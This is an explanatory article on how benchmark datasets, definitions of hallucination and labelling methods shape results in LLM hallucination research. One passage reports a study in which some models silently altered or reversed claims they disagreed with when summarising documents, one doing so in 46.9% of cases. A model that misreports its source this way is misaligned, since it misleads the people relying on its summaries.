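# How the choice of datasets shapes results in hallucination research

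## Hallucination, mitigation methods and the datasets used to test them

In research on large language models, a hallucination is output that reads fluently but is false or lacks support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives an example of a false answer, in which a model names Jeddah instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia. Unsupported output can be harder to spot because it may happen to be true. In an example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a model claims that a restaurant takes credit cards when nothing in the data it received supports this. Researchers call agreement with the world factual correctness and support by a given text faithfulness, and benchmarks differ on which of the two they test.

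Researchers have proposed many methods for reducing or detecting hallucinations. They test these methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A reported improvement may therefore reflect the choice of training and test data as well as the method.

### The main families of methods

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples, such as questions with checked answers. Abstention training is fine-tuning in which some examples teach the model to decline to answer. Developers typically find questions the model gets wrong and pair them with "I don't know". Retrieval gives the model documents or search results along with the question, so it can answer from them instead of from memory.

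Modified decoding and steering both change how a model generates text without retraining it. A model generates text one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities, and modified decoding changes how it chooses. Contrastive decoding, for example, compares two such lists, one of which is supposed to carry the model's typical errors, and penalises the words that the error-prone list favours. In work on images, that list might come from a blurred copy of the picture. Steering instead changes the activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes the probabilities, often by adding a fixed direction that seems to separate true statements from false ones.

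In the last family of methods, a detector scores each answer on how likely it is to be wrong, and the system withholds answers that score too high.

Like other mitigation methods, detectors can keep false answers from reaching the user, if the system withholds the answers they flag. Surveys often classify them separately; *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for instance, treats detection, mitigation and prevention as separate stages. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed the detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* partly for use in mitigation. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers scatter across the groups. A system can then refuse the questions with the most scatter. Niu and colleagues also used a detector to reduce the number of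 hallucinations in models' responses.

Hallucination detectors require different inputs. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing them, covers detectors that check whether several sampled answers agree, detectors that use word probabilities, and detectors that read the model's activations. The last group includes probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. Many detectors, including probes, are trained on one set of labelled answers and scored on another.

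### Eight datasets that recur

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucination benchmarks into those that measure how often models hallucinate and those that test detectors, but researchers use several of the datasets below for both.

- *TriviaQA*, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017): about 96,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. It began as a reading test with documents attached, but hallucination researchers often drop the documents.
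- *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues: about 323,000 real queries to Google. For each one, annotators marked the answer on a Wikipedia page or recorded that the page had none.
- SimpleQA, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024): 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it to 1,000 after dealing with wrong labels, near-duplicates and lopsided topics.
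- *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021): 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. It has a written-answer form and a multiple-choice form.
- *HaluEval*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023): 35,000 samples. For 30,000 of them ChatGPT wrote a deliberately wrong answer, dialogue reply or summary; the other 5,000 are ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels.
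- RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues: nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from a supplied text, in which human annotators marked every unsupported or contradictory passage.
- HaluBench, from *Lynx*, by Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024): 15,000 sets of a text, a question and an answer, with a label for whether the text supports the answer. Some of the wrong answers are right ones that GPT-4o altered slightly.
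- POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Li, Du and colleagues (2023): yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Half the objects are there. The absent ones are random, or common in the image collection, or frequent companions of something in the picture.

These datasets are not fully independent. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 15,000 items from HaluEval and another 900 from RAGTruth, so a detector that does well on HaluEval should also do well on most of HaluBench. POPE comes in several sizes. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions. It uses 500 images from each of three collections, with six questions per image for each of the three ways of choosing absent objects.

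### From a question to a score

A benchmark score depends on a series of choices, which can be illustrated with one TriviaQA question, "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" The stored answer, or reference answer, is Jack Higgins, which was a pen name of Harry Patterson.

The source of a dataset's questions largely determines how hard they are and what sort of error they provoke. A quiz enthusiast wrote the example question to entertain people. With exactly eight words, it could also have entered Natural Questions, which kept only queries that had at least eight words, were typed by several people within a short period, and led to a Wikipedia page among the top five results. SimpleQA might well have excluded it because it is about a bestseller. Its question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to discard any question for which all four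 were correct. The question would suit TruthfulQA only if many people held a false belief about the author. These differences affect mitigation results because a method that helps with obscure facts can improve little on questions that the model already answers correctly.

Then there is the matter of what the model has to do, and here the options are to pick, to judge or to write.

The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA scores a model on the probabilities it assigns to reference answers, without having it write an answer. Lin and colleagues divide the total probability of the true answers by the total for all the reference answers, true and false. If a model gave the true answer "Jack Higgins" a probability of 0.03 and the false option "Frederick Forsyth" 0.01, it would score 0.03 / 0.04, or 0.75. The remaining 0.96 does not affect the score, although it may include the answer the model would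 have written.

In judging tasks, the model receives a finished answer and decides whether it contains a hallucination. HaluEval is usually used this way. Li and colleagues chose the right or wrong answer at random for each item, so random guessing scores about 50%. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, regardless of which model is being tested. A model might never make a particular error in its own writing but still miss it in an answer it is judging, or the reverse.

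Having the model write its answer is closest to ordinary use but hardest to score, because the model can phrase the answer in any way.

Researchers also choose the data a method is trained on. Semantic entropy, the detector of Farquhar and colleagues, needs no labelled examples. A probe does, and they can come from TriviaQA itself or from a different dataset. If they come from TriviaQA, the probe has been trained on thousands of questions in the same quiz style as the one it is tested on. Lynx, the detector that Ravi and colleagues released with HaluBench, shows how similar training and test data can be. Its 2,400 training examples come from four of HaluBench's six sources, and GPT-4o altered answers in the same way for both sets. The examples were taken from the sources' training portions, so the test items themselves should be new to the detector. Good results on those four sources are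 evidence that Lynx can handle new items of a familiar kind. Results on the other two, HaluEval and a set of questions on financial documents, better indicate how it performs on unfamiliar data.

Next, someone or something has to label the answer. Suppose the model writes "That was Jack Higgins" and the reference answer is "Jack Higgins". TriviaQA's strictest rule, exact match, compares the model's whole answer with the reference and, where the reference has a Wikipedia page, with the other names Wikipedia gives for it. The model's answer fails because of the two extra words. Joshi and colleagues also report a softer measure, F1, which is based on shared words. Two of the four words in the model's answer match the reference (a precision of 1/2), and both words of the reference appear in the answer (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.67.

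Now suppose the model writes "Harry Patterson". A person who looked it up would accept this. A formula counts it as correct only if the name is on the list of aliases, and such lists can have gaps. When Joshi and colleagues checked 100 answers from an early reading system that had been marked wrong, three were valid answers missing from the key. SimpleQA instead uses an LLM judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The judge might or might not treat Patterson as a contradiction of Higgins. In the ChatGPT-written part of HaluEval, the label is set before any grading, because an answer counts as hallucinated if ChatGPT was instructed to make it so.

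The last step is to turn the labels into a score. If the model replies "I don't know", plain accuracy counts the reply as a failure, TruthfulQA counts it as truthful, and SimpleQA puts it in a separate category. In 2024, Wei and colleagues published the shares of right, wrong and unattempted answers for each model they tested. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and did not attempt the remaining 35%. GPT-4o therefore ranks first on right answers but well behind Claude on avoiding wrong ones. Wei and colleagues' summary F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, puts GPT-4o slightly ahead, at 38.4 against 35.0. If a right answer instead earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a refusal scores zero, Claude leads, with −7.2 points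 per 100 questions against −22.6.

### AUROC

Detectors need a different sort of number, because they give each answer a score and not a verdict. The usual choice is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take four invented answers to TriviaQA questions, with a suspicion score for each:

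| Question | Model's answer | Status | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the female member of Eurythmics? | Alison Moyet | Hallucinated | 0.9 |
| Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed? | Harry Patterson | Correct | 0.6 |
| In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place? | Libya | Hallucinated | 0.4 |
| What is solid CO2 commonly called? | Dry ice | Correct | 0.1 |

There are four ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. Moyet scores above both Patterson and dry ice. Libya scores above dry ice but below Patterson. The detector therefore puts three of the four pairs in the right order, which gives it an AUROC of 0.75.

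If the answer key lists only "Jack Higgins", the label for Patterson changes to hallucinated. Three answers now count as hallucinated, and all three score above the one correct answer, dry ice, so the AUROC rises to 1 even though the detector's scores haven't changed. A single label has a large effect when there are only four answers, but the same thing can happen in a large dataset if the wrong labels tend to fall on answers that the detector scores as likely hallucinations.

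AUROC also doesn't measure how accurate the remaining answers are when a system uses the detector to withhold some, because that depends on the threshold. With the correct labels, two of the four answers are right. Withholding everything above 0.8 removes only Moyet and leaves two right answers out of three. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 also removes Patterson and leaves one right answer out of two. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also report a measure that summarises the accuracy of the remaining answers over many thresholds.

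### Cohen's kappa

Because results depend so heavily on the labels, researchers often check whether two people, or a person and an LLM judge, label the same answers alike. The percentage of agreement can overstate their consistency, since some agreement happens by chance. If 90% of answers are correct, two raters who each label 90% of answers "correct" at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes it as the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If the two raters above agreed on 90% of the answers, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

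The choice between reporting raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can change which labels look more reliable. Niu and colleagues report that the two annotators of each RAGTruth response agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. About 43% of the responses contained one. If both annotators flagged responses at that rate, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.83. Li and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two raters, of 0.81 for the 5,000 human-labelled responses in HaluEval. Only 19.5% of those responses contained hallucinations, which makes chance agreement higher, so a kappa of 0.81 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 94%. The HaluEval labels therefore look slightly more reliable than RAGTruth's by raw agreement but slightly less reliable by kappa.

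## What different benchmarks count as a hallucination

High agreement between annotators shows only that they applied the same rule, and that rule differs between benchmarks. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true. Such disagreements make hallucination rates very hard to compare across models and datasets, according to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025).

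### Unsupported by the source or false about the world

The source-based meaning is the older one. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true.

RAGTruth, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, also counts details that the source text doesn't support as hallucinations, even if they may be true. Niu and colleagues chose this definition because models often get details wrong when they add them from memory, which can be partly a result of that memory being out of date. They flagged the unsupported details that may be true, so other researchers can exclude them and score the same responses by a looser definition.

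Once models could answer questions without source text, researchers began to use "hallucination" for false statements about the world as well. TruthfulQA and SimpleQA test for these. Some benchmark designers recognise both meanings. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of 827 questions in Arabic, distinguishes factual hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations.

A source-based test has the practical advantage that the annotator needs only the source. But Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, argue that the score partly measures how well a model follows instructions, because to do well it has to restrict itself to the given text when told to.

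### Inconsistent with the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from factual error. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with information the model had access to, either in its input or in its training data. Hallucination is intrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input.

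Their examples concern the Summer Olympics. In late 2024, a user asks a model whose training data end in September 2023 when the latest Games took place, and it answers with Tokyo in 2021. This is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it matches the training data and so isn't a hallucination. If the model answers "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, the hallucination is extrinsic. If the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but contradicts the document, so it is an intrinsic hallucination.

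By this definition TruthfulQA mostly doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that repeats a popular myth may be reproducing its training data accurately. Bang and colleagues define hallucination this way partly because hallucinations and other factual errors have different remedies. Declining to answer when confidence is low reduces hallucination but doesn't give the model the missing facts, which retrieval can supply.

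Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. They have a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, and they count the tested model's attempted answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or unverifiable. In another test, they ask about things that don't exist and so should not appear in the training data, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse.

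Fan and colleagues agree with the underlying idea but find "inconsistent with training data" hard to apply. A claim that conflicts with a Wikipedia article may still match the training data, because the model may have learned it from another source. They consider this a particular problem for long, open-ended answers. Outside their coding tasks, they therefore make the model cite a source for its factual claims, then check that the source exists and supports what the model wrote. Citations are much easier to check than training data, but a model could state a fact that it learned correctly and attach the wrong reference, and HalluHard would count the claim as hallucinated.

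For short questions, the distinction between training data and the world may matter less than has been argued. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions come from Wikipedia, and Bang and colleagues found that models rank in much the same order on SimpleQA as on the team's own Wikipedia questions. The distinction matters more for recent events and common myths, where the training data are most likely to be wrong.

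### Two formulas and four answers

Question-answering benchmarks usually have no source document, but they still involve faithfulness because annotators or programs compare each answer with a stored reference answer. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write the two possible criteria as formulas. They treat an answer *a* as a set of claims and compare each claim *c* with the reference answers *R*. Here, R ⊨ c means that the reference answers give enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c means that they don't, and R ⊨ ¬c means that they contradict it.

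- Unfaithful: there is a claim c in a such that R ⊭ c.
- Factually wrong: there is a claim c in a such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is specific and false.

A specific claim is one that somebody could look up, such as a name, a date or a number. It matters whether a reference contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it, because a claim missing from the reference makes an answer unfaithful but not necessarily factually wrong.

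TriviaQA includes a question about who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, a novel published in 1975. The only reference answer is "Jack Higgins."

| Answer | Unfaithful? | Factually wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Higgins | No | No |
| Jack Higgins, in 1975 | Yes | No |
| Jack Higgins, in 1985 | Yes | Yes |
| Frederick Forsyth | Yes | Yes |

The two criteria give different results only for the second answer. The added year is correct but unsupported, because the reference contains no date.

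If the reference is true, every factually wrong answer is also unfaithful, because a true reference can't support a false claim. Measuring faithfulness instead of factual correctness can therefore only increase the number of hallucinations counted. The extra ones are counted against models that volunteer correct details missing from the reference, so a method that only shortened answers could seem to reduce hallucination.

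The factual criterion also depends on the reference, because an answer that contradicts the reference counts as wrong even if the reference is mistaken. TruthfulQA includes a question about which Asian countries have legal cannabis, and its stored answer is that recreational use is illegal in all of them. Bang and colleagues point out that Thailand temporarily decriminalised cannabis after the benchmark came out. During that period, a model that named Thailand would have been marked wrong.

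HalluScore differs on the third answer. When a response answers the main question but adds a made-up fact, Alansari and Luqman label it separately as a partial hallucination but count it among the non-hallucinated responses. Under the factual formula of Valjakka and colleagues, the wrong date alone makes the whole answer a hallucination.

Research papers don't always make clear which criterion they use. Valjakka and colleagues looked at five papers that propose hallucination detectors, including the semantic entropy paper by Farquhar and colleagues. All five labelled short answers by comparing them with the reference, without separately checking whether they were true. Valjakka and colleagues classify this as a test of faithfulness. In another part of their work, Farquhar and colleagues did check truth directly, by hand-labelling individual claims in generated biographies. The choice of criterion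 can affect the labels. In a labelling experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, language models prompted to judge faithfulness mostly erred by flagging answers that people had accepted as factually correct.

### A unified definition

Liu and colleagues propose to treat all these definitions as versions of one. In their view a hallucination is a sign, visible in the output, that the model has an inaccurate picture of some reference world. They ask the designers of each benchmark to specify three things:

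- the reference world, which determines what counts as true (a document, a database, a chessboard or the real world);
- the view, meaning the part of that world that the model can see;
- the conflict policy, which settles which source wins when two disagree.

Together these determine whether each claim in the output is true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false; unknown claims don't count. In one example, a retrieved document says Freedonia is a fictional country with no capital, and the policy is to follow retrieved documents when sources conflict. A model that names a capital hallucinates. If it adds that Freedonia has two million people, that claim is unknown, because the document gives no population.

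In the Sherlock Holmes case, the reply that Holmes has no real address is a hallucination if the reference world is the supplied sentence, but correct if the reference world is the real world.

RAGTruth is a harder test for the unified definition. The reference world seems to be the supplied text, the model is given all of it, and the text takes precedence in any conflict. The unsupported claim that a restaurant takes credit cards then counts as unknown, so it isn't a hallucination under the unified definition, although RAGTruth labels it as one. Niu and colleagues found that baseless additions were considerably more common than contradictions, so most of the passages they marked might no longer count as hallucinations.

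One solution is to assume the text is complete, as Liu and colleagues do in an example about summarizing a news article. Anything the text omits is then false, so the credit-card claim becomes a hallucination. But RAGTruth also contains business records with empty fields. If the Wi-Fi field is empty and the model writes that the restaurant has no Wi-Fi, Niu and colleagues count this as a hallucination, because an empty field isn't the same as "no". If the record were assumed complete, the empty field would mean the restaurant has no Wi-Fi, and the model's statement would be true.

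Both labels can be reproduced by checking a different claim, that the *text* states the restaurant takes cards or has no Wi-Fi, since the text states neither. The framework can therefore accommodate RAGTruth, but only if the designers also specify how to treat claims that the source leaves open. Liu and colleagues mention this as part of defining truth, and it deserves as much attention as the other three choices because the two formulas of Valjakka and colleagues differ in how they treat such claims.

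The questions work better as a check on HalluLens. Its definition uses the training data as the reference world, but its short-question test uses Wikipedia. Stating this explicitly would expose the gap that Fan and colleagues criticise. The conflict policy is more awkward, because Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. If the data contain two birth dates for the same person, a model may give either, so both dates would have to be true in the reference world. The rule is workable for scoring, but it no longer describes a world in the ordinary sense.

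Liu and colleagues accept that their framework leaves room for judgement. Benchmark designers still have to decide how to split an answer into claims, and sources may conflict with no obvious way to tell which is right. For open questions, they recommend a limited reference with a fixed date, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. If TruthfulQA's answers had been dated, readers could at least have seen that the one about cannabis might become outdated.

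### Why one definition is not enough

Liu and colleagues argue that a common definition of hallucination is useful even if summarization, question answering and web-browsing agents need different tests and fixes, because a common framework helps to explain why a fix works in one setting and not in another. For instance, it can explain how a model gets better at faithful summaries and worse at factual accuracy. This is a good argument for stating the assumptions behind a benchmark, but the resulting scores still aren't interchangeable, because each choice of reference world produces a different test.

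For some tasks, factual correctness is the wrong goal. A program that extracts information from clinical notes should preserve the symptoms a patient reported, even if they conflict with medical knowledge. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) uses this example and tests how well models report claims they tend to reject. Its dataset has 940 pairs of documents, and each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair follow the same template, but one contains a claim that models tend to accept and the other contains a conflicting claim. The models had to summarize the documents. A summary could include a separate disclaimer and still count as faithful.

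Every model that Zahraei and colleagues tested was less faithful to the conflicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points with a plain prompt. Some models refused or added corrections, which a reader would notice, but others changed the claim silently. On topics such as health misinformation and social bias, one version of the open model Tulu-3 70B reported the opposite of the source, with no warning, in 46.9% of cases, up from 6.2% before a round of training on preferred and rejected answers. The documents are artificial and a language model labelled the summaries, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

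Zahraei and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for invented content, so they don't apply it to a summary that reverses its source. Such a summary is still unfaithful under the faithfulness formula. It could get full marks on a benchmark that checks only facts, since the reversed claim may well be true. A source-based definition is therefore worth keeping for summaries and extraction. But someone who asks a model a medical question wants the correct answer, even if an old document contradicts it.

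### How the definition changes the verdict on a method

The definition of hallucination can matter a lot when documents are outdated. A benchmark might have 100 questions, each with a document that contains an answer, where 80 documents are current and 20 are outdated. One question asks which country holds the men's football World Cup, and its document, from 2024, gives Argentina. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that this was correct from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model with newer training data could give the current answer instead.

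Suppose the model at first copies its answer from 90% of the current documents and 30% of the outdated ones, and otherwise answers from memory. For simplicity, assume its memory is wrong whenever it differs from a current document and right whenever it differs from an outdated one. A developer then trains it to copy the document every time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Current document, copied (faithful, correct) | 72 | 80 |
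| Current document, ignored (unfaithful, wrong) | 8 | 0 |
| Outdated document, copied (faithful, wrong) | 6 | 20 |
| Outdated document, ignored (unfaithful, correct) | 14 | 0 |
| **All unfaithful answers** | **22** | **0** |
| **All wrong answers** | **14** | **20** |

For the same model and the same answers, the training eliminated hallucinations if the term means answers that the document doesn't support, but raised their rate from 14% to 20% if it means false answers. When the reference documents were accurate, every false answer was also unsupported. An outdated document can support a false claim, so an answer can now be faithful to the document and still be wrong.

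The result also depends on the mix of documents. Copying corrects 10% of the answers that come with current documents and makes 70% of those that come with outdated ones wrong. If *u* is the share of outdated documents, the share of correct answers changes by 0.1(1 − *u*) − 0.7*u*, which is positive when *u* is below one in eight. On a benchmark with carefully updated documents, the same training would improve both scores, and researchers would miss the risk of copying from outdated documents.

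Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured a similar effect with an instruction in place of training. They collected 317 cases in which medical guidance, law, software documentation or platform policy had changed, and counted how often an outdated document made a model abandon an answer it had given correctly without the document. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened for 37% of the correct answers from a Qwen model and 30% of those from a Llama model. With an instruction to follow it, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. That comparison covers only 51 and 53 questions, but the instruction made 19 answers wrong in each model and corrected none. A benchmark that scored answers by whether the document supported them would probably have recorded most of these changes as improvements.

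Making a model more factual can also make it less faithful to the information it is given. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, tested methods for improving factuality. One of them, a steering method called TruthX, raised the score of Llama-2-7B-chat on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2%. To test faithfulness, Bi and colleagues gave the model invented facts, such as that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity*, and asked questions whose answers followed from them. With ten worked examples in the prompt, TruthX lowered the share of expected answers from 81.3% to 32.7%.

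Some of that drop could reflect damage to the model's reasoning, because the questions require several steps. But Bi and colleagues also examined the model's internal scores for possible next words. Across the methods they studied, words expressing the invented facts had become less likely and words expressing remembered facts more likely. This fits their explanation that the methods made the model rely too heavily on its memory. Because the supplied facts were false, the same behaviour would have raised the model's score on a benchmark of factual correctness.

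## How answers are labelled right or wrong

Whichever definition of hallucination researchers choose, they have to apply it to thousands of free-text answers. People can usually read only a small share of these, so researchers label the rest with a formula, an entailment model or an LLM judge. This choice can change which detector or mitigation method scores best.

### Word overlap and answer length

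One common formula, ROUGE-L, was originally used to score summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that series, and recall is the share of the reference's words. Researchers usually combine the two into F1 and count an answer as hallucinated if it scores below a chosen threshold.

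*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, where the reference answer is "1813". The table compares the long answer quoted in the paper with a shorter one.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1813 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 1/12 | 1 | 0.15 |

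With a threshold of 0.3, the short answer is labelled correct and the long one is labelled a hallucination, although both give the right year. An answer of *n* words that contains the full *m*-word reference scores 2*m*/(*m* + *n*). If the reference is a single word, every answer of six words or more scores below 0.3.

Scoring answers by word overlap with a reference can mark short wrong answers as correct. When the reference is "24 episodes", the answer "23 episodes" shares one word out of two and scores 0.5 on ROUGE-L. Four of the five detector papers that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed used this metric, with thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5. One of them accepted a score of exactly 0.5, while others required a higher score, so this wrong answer could get either label even at the same nominal threshold.

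ROUGE-L also gives no credit for synonyms. For example, when a question asks what topographic maps show, the answer "elevation" scores zero against the reference "relief". Measures such as BERTScore are meant to solve this by comparing a language model's internal representations of the words. But when Janiak and colleagues compared several measures with an LLM judge's labels, BERTScore agreed with the labels less than ROUGE-L did.

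### Entailment models and human labels

Developers train entailment models to decide whether one text follows from another. These models label an answer by checking whether it follows from the reference, which applies the faithfulness criterion literally.

Valjakka and colleagues tested an entailment model on 900 answers from three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each model had answered the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). One annotator labelled all the answers by hand for factual correctness, looking things up when the reference didn't settle a claim, and accepted 499 of them. The entailment model flagged 468 of those 499 as hallucinated. A reference such as "Melbourne" entails hardly any complete sentence about Melbourne, even if the sentence is accurate.

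On the same answers, ROUGE-L mostly made the opposite error, accepting hallucinations as correct, because Valjakka and colleagues tuned its threshold to fit the human labels. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual ones. On answers held out from the tuning, ROUGE-L's kappa with the annotator was only 0.35 to 0.47. A high threshold rejects long correct answers, and a threshold low enough to accept them also accepts wrong answers.

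The human labels aren't perfect either. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them (kappa = 0.81). Kappa was lower, at 0.69, on TruthfulQA, where answers tend to be long and discursive.

### Label errors that favour some detectors

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong labels can bias a comparison between detectors if the errors are related to the detectors' scores. Unrelated errors pull every detector's AUROC toward 0.5 but give none of them an advantage.

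Suppose that a share α of the answers labelled hallucinated are really correct, and a share β of those labelled correct are really hallucinated. If a detector scores the mislabelled answers like other answers of their true kind, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.64. The gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, but their ranking stays the same.

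Answer length breaks this assumption. Some detectors use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a model gives every word a probability of 0.9, a 10-word answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 30-word answer 0.04. The detector therefore rates the longer answer as far more likely to be wrong, although the model was equally confident about each word. ROUGE-L also gives the longer answer a lower score. The detector and ROUGE-L can therefore both mark a long, correct answer as wrong, and their agreement counts as a success for the detector.

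Santilli and colleagues scored the same detectors with seven labelling rules, on answers from four models to questions from four datasets. They also tested a detector that used only the answer's length. It was competitive with the others when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when they came from LLM judges.

Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. LLM judges agreed best with the human labels, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that uses only recall and accepts an answer if it contains the whole reference. This rule ignores length, but a model could exploit it by listing several candidate answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges, checked against human labels before each new use. They also warn that a judge can share errors with a detector, for instance if both use the same language model.

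Outside such controlled comparisons, it is hard to know which errors a set of labels contains. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a benchmark, Trivia+, with three sets of deliberately noisy labels, in which the noise depends on the item. In its experiments, label noise hindered hallucination detection.

### The same detectors with two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues tested how much the labelling method affects the measured performance of published detectors. They had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of TriviaQA, NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions with short answers) and SQuAD (a reading-comprehension dataset, used here without its passages). They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

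The table shows each detector's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt. The detector in the first row uses answer length alone.

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Length of one answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | How many dimensions the model's activations spread over | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Variation among sampled answers, read from activations | 0.873 | 0.669 |
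| Perplexity | How improbable the model found the words of its answer, on average | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Scatter of sampled answers across different meanings | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Average improbability per word over several samples | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | Overall spread of activations in one answer | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy ranks fourth of the six detectors with ROUGE-L labels and first with the judge's labels, while perplexity falls from third to fifth. Answer length alone beats all six with ROUGE-L labels, which suggests that their scores on those labels mostly reflect how well they recognise long answers.

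The paper's abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. This figure is the fall in perplexity's AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the fall is 31%. Neither percentage accounts for random guessing, which already scores 0.5. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

Mistral on NQ-Open is also an extreme case. For Llama, three of the six detectors scored slightly or clearly higher with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's, averaged over the three datasets. Semantic entropy, for example, rose from 0.751 to 0.760. The conclusion that performance drops steeply for all methods therefore doesn't hold for Llama. Verbosity probably explains much of the difference. The prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, but the models often gave longer ones. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labelled only 7.8% of Mistral's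 answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct. For Llama, the figures were 24.2% and 43.2%.

Janiak and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. With ROUGE-L labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

How answers are labelled can also reverse the conclusion about whether a mitigation method works. Janiak and colleagues tried a simple method, adding worked examples to the prompt, using five questions with one- or two-word answers.

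| Model and dataset | ROUGE-L: without → with examples | Judge: without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 7.8% → 20.9% | 39.0% → 35.8% |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 24.2% → 28.1% | 43.2% → 29.2% |
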